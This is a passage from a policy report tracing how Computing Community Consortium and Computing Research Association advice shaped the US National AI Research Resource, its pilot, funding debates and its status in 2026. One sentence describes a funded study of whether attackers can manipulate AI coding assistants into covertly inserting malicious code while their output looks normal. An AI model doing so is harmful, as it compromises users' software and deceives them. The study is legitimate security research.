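| Privacy at every stage, with technical methods for using confidential data | Privacy rules from the start and a secure zone, but no specific role for the proposed methods in the security plan | Partly adopted |
| Reliance on commercial clouds where public systems cannot match them | Commercial clouds alongside publicly funded computers | Partly adopted |
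| AI research embedded in hospitals and laboratories | No such institutions among the NAIRR's components | Absent |
| Training from school through adult education | Teaching materials, computing for classes and support for students and people retraining, but no school programs or degree grants | Partly adopted |

To protect privacy, the Task Force's security plan relied on approved projects, trained users, secure computing environments and checks on exported results, rather than the techniques Bradley and colleagues had suggested. The checks on results do match another of CCC's requests, that restrictions on a dataset should also apply to whatever researchers derive from it. The Task Force also created a Technology Advisory Board to advise on privacy technologies, so the NAIRR could still adopt the methods CCC suggested.

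The Task Force was much less worried than CCC about wasteful public investment. It wanted agencies to consider expanding existing university and laboratory computers and buying new machines dedicated to AI, as well as renting time from cloud companies. This is compatible with the joint response's request for both public and private providers, but harder to reconcile with the response's claim that the government could not rival commercial clouds.

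The Task Force's recommendations match CCC's input most closely on investment. The Operating Entity would have much the same coordinating role as XSEDE, and the Task Force added the planned hardware funding that XSEDE had lacked. It kept the competitions through which agencies choose providers, but scheduled them every two years and specified their cost. The final design also somewhat resembles CCC's example of the COVID-19 computing consortium, because the Operating Entity's leaders would control 5 to 10 percent of the resources, partly for emergencies such as the pandemic.

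### Agreement or influence?

Most of the matches between CCC's input and the Task Force's recommendations have other plausible sources. Congress had already instructed the Task Force to cover data, privacy and training, so the final report would have addressed those topics in some form even without CCC's input.

Other respondents also wanted a federated system. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had raised the subject in its answer to the first RFI, and its *C_TEC RFI Response National AI Research Resource Interim Report* (2022) repeated its support for a "federated, hybrid cloud-enabled computing resource." The Chamber represents businesses and had no obvious reason to borrow the idea from academic computer scientists.

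Even the match on investment may owe little to CCC. Dan Stanzione, a Task Force member, ran the supercomputing center at the University of Texas at Austin, and Michael Norman headed CloudBank. Manish Parashar, who became co-chair in October 2021, directed NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure. People in these jobs would have known without CCC's help how NSF paid for supercomputers and what was wrong with the arrangement, though CCC may have strengthened their case.

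Stanford could also claim success. Ho and King (2022), in *Feedback on the National Artificial Intelligence Research Task Force's Interim Report*, wrote that most of the interim recommendations "aligned very closely" with Stanford's own white paper. They called for a "dual investment strategy" for computing, and the final mix of rented and publicly funded machines is closer to Stanford's position than to CCC's. Li's seat on the Task Force also gave Stanford a more direct way to influence it than a written comment. But Ho and King wanted to restrict access to researchers at universities and colleges for the first three years of a pilot, while the Task Force's main plan also admitted nonprofits, agencies and some small businesses.

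In the executive summary and the chapters on goals and governance of its final report, the NAIRR Task Force named some of its models but did not mention CCC or the AI Roadmap. It cited a National Research Council review for the division of authority among agencies, and gave ACCESS, the Open Science Grid and the National Research Platform as examples for the open zone. ACCESS follows the XSEDE model that Bradley and colleagues had recommended, but NSF launched it independently of the NAIRR.

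The AI-ready hospital is the only request in the table that the Task Force left out entirely. Its inclusion would have been better evidence of CCC's influence, because the idea was distinctive and went well beyond what Congress had asked for. The decade-long commitment, which also came from the AI Roadmap, became a six-year budget. CCC had more success with requests it shared with people who already ran research computing than with its requests for the NAIRR to build the institutions in the AI Roadmap.

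Much of the final report also covers matters the joint response had left open, such as the lead agency, metrics, governance and cost.

CCC claimed no credit for the final design when it announced the report on February 2, 2023. In *The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Releases Final Report*, Hunter (2023) summarized the plan in eight points, praised the Task Force's "rigorous, open process" and linked to CCC's 2022 response. Hunter did not assess the plan or compare it with what CCC had requested.

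## The pilot and CCC's advocacy since 2024

The Task Force had treated a pilot as optional. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that gave NSF 90 days to start one, and NSF opened it on January 24, 2024, with plans to run it for two years. Eleven federal agencies and 25 companies and nonprofits took part at launch. Congress had appropriated nothing for the Task Force's $2.6 billion plan, so agencies drew on existing budgets and outside partners contributed goods and services, as McKenzie reported in *AI Research Advocates Seek to Democratize US Supercomputing Infrastructure* (2024).

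### How the pilot works

The pilot mostly matches researchers with computing time, datasets, AI models or training offered by agencies, universities and companies. Researchers apply through one website. Much of the government's share is time on supercomputers it already funded, at national laboratories and at universities in Texas, Illinois and elsewhere.

NSF lists what each outside partner promised. NVIDIA's contribution was the largest with a stated value, at $30 million, including $24 million of cloud computing. Microsoft offered $20 million in cloud credits. The contributions with a stated value total about $57 million. This excludes contributions without a stated value, such as one million hours on GPUs, the processors that most AI research uses. A million hours equals about 114 GPUs running for a year.

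Some of the gifts have conditions. Anthropic offered access to its Claude model for 10 researchers working on climate change. OpenAI reserved up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and AI's effects on society. These conditions let donors partly decide which research the pilot can support, a mild form of the dependence on companies that AI Now and Data & Society had warned about. Government contributions could be precarious too. To support the pilot, the Department of Energy kept its Summit supercomputer running past its planned retirement, but as of February 2024 it was still due to shut down that October, less than halfway through the pilot.

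*National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot Overview* (Antypas and Suarez, 2024) explained how to apply to the pilot. Researchers and educators at US universities, nonprofits and government agencies are eligible, as are startups and small businesses with federal grants. Applicants write three pages on the project's goal, the computing, storage and support it needs, and the team's experience. Reviewers consider requests in monthly batches, and a committee matches the successful ones to suitable machines.

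According to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, requests have no upper limit, but a project that needs more than its chosen machine has available may have to move to another. Successful applicants receive resources but no money for the research itself, so they need other funding for salaries. This probably favors researchers who already have grants, although the NAIRR's main purpose is to widen access.

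The first call closed on March 1, 2024, with more than 150 requests. By its second anniversary the pilot had supported over 600 research teams and 6,000 students, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. In September 2026 NSF counted over 800 projects, and Bruch counted about 900 research teams and educators. The partners had grown to 13 agencies besides NSF and 28 outside organizations. These totals cover only those who received support, so they don't measure unmet demand.

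The projects vary widely. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested whether an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting malicious code while their output looked normal. A Cornell group built a simulator in which AI systems tie and untie knots, and found that the systems performed worse as the knots became more complex. Both are useful studies of AI systems' weaknesses that don't require training a model as large as a leading company's.

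Researchers sometimes needed more than access to a catalog of resources. Government Technology reported that making researchers aware of the resources remained a challenge. *Two Years In*, by OpenMined, a nonprofit partner that makes privacy software, concluded that researchers also need training and continuing help. The pilot now has a "deep partnership" track in which a partner works closely with a research team over a longer period.

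OpenMined's software helps researchers work with sensitive data held in different places. Another partner, Datavant, provides a way to link health records while protecting privacy. The pilot therefore includes the general kind of technology that Bradley and colleagues recommended in 2021. The organizations that make this technology donated it, which is a simpler explanation for its inclusion than CCC's advice.

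### Many small projects or a few large ones?

At a House hearing in February 2024, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that the NAIRR should set aside part of its resources for "a small number of big-ticket projects each year" and that a consortium should choose them. Otherwise, Clark said, computing limits would prevent some researchers from doing their work at all. Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge National Laboratory agreed and cited the COVID-19 computing consortium as a precedent.

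At the hearing, Tess deBlanc-Knowles of NSF measured success differently, by the number of underserved researchers the pilot reached and the variety of their projects. Louay Chamra, a dean at Oakland University in Michigan, wanted programs specifically for universities with less research funding. Even at Georgia Tech, which spends around $200 million a year on AI-related research, one researcher had used up an institute's monthly $1,000 ChatGPT budget in a day by switching to a more advanced model. A small allocation would solve that kind of problem, and many more researchers have such problems than have plans for a very large model.

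Even concentrating the pilot's resources would not put academics on a par with companies. OpenAI reportedly spent over $100 million developing GPT-4, a 2023 model (Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2025, *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure*). The pilot's $57 million in priced gifts would have covered little more than half of that. Company spending has since grown far larger. The Stargate Project aims to invest up to $500 billion in American AI infrastructure, nearly 200 times the cost of the Task Force's whole plan (Gill, 2025, *Securing America's Future in AI*). Companies produced more than 90 percent of 2025's notable AI models, according to Stanford figures cited in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026).

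Clark's proposal still makes sense for projects that are worthless when half finished, such as training an open model for one branch of science. The pilot has accommodated some of these projects. EleutherAI, a nonprofit, contributed 100,000 GPU hours toward one such model.

A shared research instrument can avoid part of the trade-off. For example, the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University uses NAIRR resources and a supercomputer in Illinois to let researchers examine the internal computations of large language models. This way, one large allocation can serve many small groups, though only for studying existing models.

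CCC and CRA have not taken a clear side. Foster and colleagues had leaned toward broad access, while Taufer and colleagues asked for support at every scale, from individual researchers to centers spanning several universities. Supporting every scale is a reasonable long-term goal, but it gives NSF little help in deciding how to divide a fixed amount of computing.

### What CCC and CRA asked for

On the day the pilot launched, NSF published an RFI about how researchers and teachers would use the NAIRR and what obstacles they faced. CCC first responded to the pilot with *Shaping the Future of AI Research and Education with the NAIRR* (Gill, 2024), which urged CCC's readers to answer the RFI and invited suggestions for a response from CCC itself.

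CCC probably did not respond to NSF's *Request for Information on Researcher and Educator Use Cases* (2024). It usually lists its submissions, and its list for 2024 includes four responses to other federal requests but none to this one. The questions also suited individual laboratories better than a national committee. Government records cannot show whether CCC responded because, according to the request, respondents used an online form and the agencies reserved the right to publish only aggregate results.

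NSF received about 1,000 responses anyway. *Broadening Access to AI Resources* (Antypas, 2024) presents early results. The most common planned use was applying AI to another field, at 29 percent of the answers, compared with 22 percent for research on AI itself. This supports the view of Foster and colleagues that scientists outside AI also needed the infrastructure.

In September 2024, CRA joined technology trade groups and others in asking House leaders to pass the CREATE AI Act, which would establish the NAIRR in law. Their letter, posted by the software industry association SIIA (2024), made the main arguments for the resource: lower costs for startups and smaller colleges, hands-on training for students, and competition with China. Committees in both chambers had approved the bill that summer, but the Congress ended without enacting it.

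CCC and CRA made four further statements in the first half of 2025, and their requests for the NAIRR varied:

| Date | Statement | Request for the NAIRR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | CCC's statement on funding academic AI research | None |
| March | CRA's response on the White House's AI Action Plan, with help from CCC and CRA-Industry | Full funding "without delay" |
| May | CRA's response on the national AI research strategy, with help from CCC | None in CCC's published summary |
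| June | CRA's paper by Taufer and colleagues | Full funding "without delay", with further programs to follow |

The February statement called for more federal and industry money for university research. Gill also took the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model as evidence that innovation in AI might need much less capital than people had thought. This is a good argument for funding academics, but it somewhat weakens the case for giving them a large national computing resource.

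In the more specific March response, *CRA's Response to the Request for Information*, Aiken, Allen and colleagues (2025) paired the NAIRR with FASST, a proposed Department of Energy program on AI for science and national security. They argued that the NAIRR would serve researchers broadly while FASST would support deeper work on the department's own problems. They did not give a sum for either program or say whether "fully fund" meant the Task Force's $2.6 billion.

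Any effect of this response would be hard to trace. The White House received 8,755 submissions, according to the Computing Community Consortium, and Aiken and colleagues gave the government permission to reuse their text without attribution. The resulting plan supported the NAIRR and its partnerships with companies, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (2026). But the pilot was already running, and NSF and dozens of partners had their own reasons to continue it.

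The May response mainly defended science outside AI. CCC's summary, *CRA and CCC Respond to OSTP RFI* (2025), described AI as an amplifier that depends on strong research in the fields that supply its data and questions.

Taufer and colleagues made the fullest case in June. They wrote that neither the NAIRR nor FASST had been "fully authorized or appropriated". They argued that buying chips once would not be enough, because hardware becomes obsolete and users need continuing training and support. They also thought outsiders could not properly evaluate companies' models without access to advanced computing, which companies have little incentive to give them. This last argument is the strongest, because companies are least likely to pay for independent scrutiny of their own products.

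The paper is CRA's, but it has close ties to CCC's earlier work through four of its authors. Yolanda Gil had co-led the AI Roadmap, and Nadya Bliss and William Gropp had co-written the joint response. Bliss and Gropp had also joined the discussion among CCC council members and CRA staff that informed the February statement, as had Manish Parashar, who had co-chaired the Task Force while at NSF. Because Parashar had helped design the NAIRR and by 2025 was asking Congress to fund it, agreement between CRA's requests and the Task Force's plan had become even weaker evidence of CRA's influence.

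The emphasis changed over these 18 months. Gill's 2024 post was mainly about access, with a skilled workforce as one of its benefits, and quoted the aim of protecting "privacy, civil rights, and civil liberties". The 2025 documents begin with American leadership in AI. Aiken and colleagues made a separate workforce request, for retraining and student research. Taufer and colleagues returned to access at length and listed community colleges, tribal colleges, small businesses and local governments among those who needed it. The underlying request hardly changed, so the new emphasis looks like an adjustment to a new administration. NSF made a similar adjustment. One of the pilot's four goals in 2024 was to increase the diversity of talent in AI, and by 2026 the corresponding goal was to expand the AI workforce.

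CRA was also becoming worried about who would pay for the NAIRR. When House sponsors reintroduced the CREATE AI Act in spring 2025, they left out an authorized funding level and added a section allowing donations. CRA's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) warned that NSF might have to take the money from its other programs, and asked whether running the NAIRR without federal support was "prudent". CRA had called for full funding only weeks earlier. The positions are consistent, since CRA wanted the NAIRR funded with new money rather than money from existing research grants. Gil and Selman had set the same condition for the National AI Infrastructure in 2019.

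### Where the NAIRR stands in December 2026

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF kept it going and is now turning it into a permanent program. In September, NSF announced the NAIRR Operations Center, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center leads with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The center will run the national portal, coordinate resource providers, support users and take over suitable functions from the pilot. It is close to the Operating Entity that the Task Force designed, and the Task Force had members from both centers' universities.

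The center's budget is much smaller, though. It gets $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year, while the Task Force wanted $55 million to $65 million a year for the Operating Entity. The award covers operations and coordination but not research or new machines, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. The NAIRR therefore still depends on agencies, universities and companies for computing.

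NSF has added money through related programs. In July 2026 it announced $83 million for national data systems, and in August a $100 million program of state and regional AI hubs to give researchers and students more access to computing. The Operations Center will coordinate with both.

The hubs are the best recent evidence of CRA's influence, though it is unclear whether CRA changed the outcome or only helped convene the discussion. According to OpenMined, CRA and NSF held a summit with companies and philanthropies on how states could pool their computing. OpenMined named New York's Empire AI as a leading example. NSF also discussed hubs at a March 2026 workshop with CASC (2026), a coalition of academic computing centers, and presented the program as a response to a White House science report.

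Congress has not yet made the NAIRR permanent in law. Senator Young's office (2026) announced a Senate version of the CREATE AI Act on April 29, 2026, and the House science committee approved the House version in June. The House bill had gone no further by August, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026), and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, could also seek to make the NAIRR permanent through his draft AI framework with Representative Lori Trahan. That draft would also override many state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), so it is likely to be more controversial than the NAIRR alone.

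Neither the House committee nor Senator Young's office lists CRA among the current bill's supporters. This fits CRA's doubts about a NAIRR without new money, but both lists are short and may be incomplete.

NSF's budget helps explain those doubts. The NSF office that runs the pilot spent $249 million on all its programs in fiscal 2025, excluding a large computing facility in Texas (NSF, 2026). The Task Force's plan would have cost an average of about $433 million a year. NSF could not fund that without deep cuts elsewhere, and it had already begun terminating grants in April 2025. In January 2026, CRA and AAAI signed a joint letter, published by CASC (2026), that thanked congressional appropriators for supporting fundamental research while it was under threat.

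CCC's own position is more secure. In August 2026 NSF renewed its funding for four years, through 2030 (Mackoul, 2026, *NSF Funds Four More Years of CCC Visioning*). CCC will continue to answer federal RFIs, but Mackoul named sustainable computing, AI for hardware design and quantum computing as upcoming topics, not the NAIRR. CCC also still depends on NSF, which runs the NAIRR, so it has good access to the people in charge and some reason to be careful about criticizing them.

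### What exists of the National AI Infrastructure

The AI Roadmap's four-part plan has come into being unevenly:

| Part of the plan | Nearest equivalent in 2026 | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open AI platforms and resources | The NAIRR and NSF's data programs | Few physical testbeds, such as homes and hospitals fitted with sensors |
| Community-driven challenges | Separate competitions, some with NAIRR partners | No lasting national program run by the competitors |
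| National AI research centers | NSF's AI Institutes | Far smaller budgets and shorter commitments |
| Mission-driven AI laboratories | Projects in the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission | No network of permanent AI-ready hospitals or schools |

The AI Institutes are closest in form to the Roadmap's proposed centers, since each brings several institutions together around a theme. NSF's first institutes received about $20 million each over five years, or $4 million a year, while Gil and Selman wanted about $100 million a year for at least a decade. The institutes also use the NAIRR. Researchers at the AI Institute for Resilient Agriculture used its computers to train a model that identifies crop pests on more than 134 million images paired with text.

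There has been less progress on challenges. Google offered to work with the pilot on competitions through Kaggle, its data science platform, and the patent office promised to support public challenges. But in 2025 Taufer and colleagues were still asking for an agenda of "AI Grand Challenges" that the public would help choose and the government would update regularly.

For the laboratories, lack of federal money is no longer a sufficient explanation. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI, has more than $5 billion and a first round of 278 projects, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Its partners have committed at least another $800 million in computing, models, expertise and funding, according to the Department of Energy (2026). The mission is much closer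 than the NAIRR to the scale of the AI Roadmap, and it shares the Roadmap's idea of directing AI research at national problems. However, it resembles FASST more than the working hospitals and schools Gil and Selman had in mind.

The idea of involving hospitals still has supporters. Klosowski proposed in November 2026 that public agencies fund projects in which hospitals and universities pool computing and learn from one another's data while each keeps control of its own. Klosowski saw the new Operations Center as a place for NSF to test how institutions could contribute to the NAIRR as well as use it. That would cost far less than a permanent laboratory with 50 AI researchers, but someone would still have to pay for the staff and electricity.
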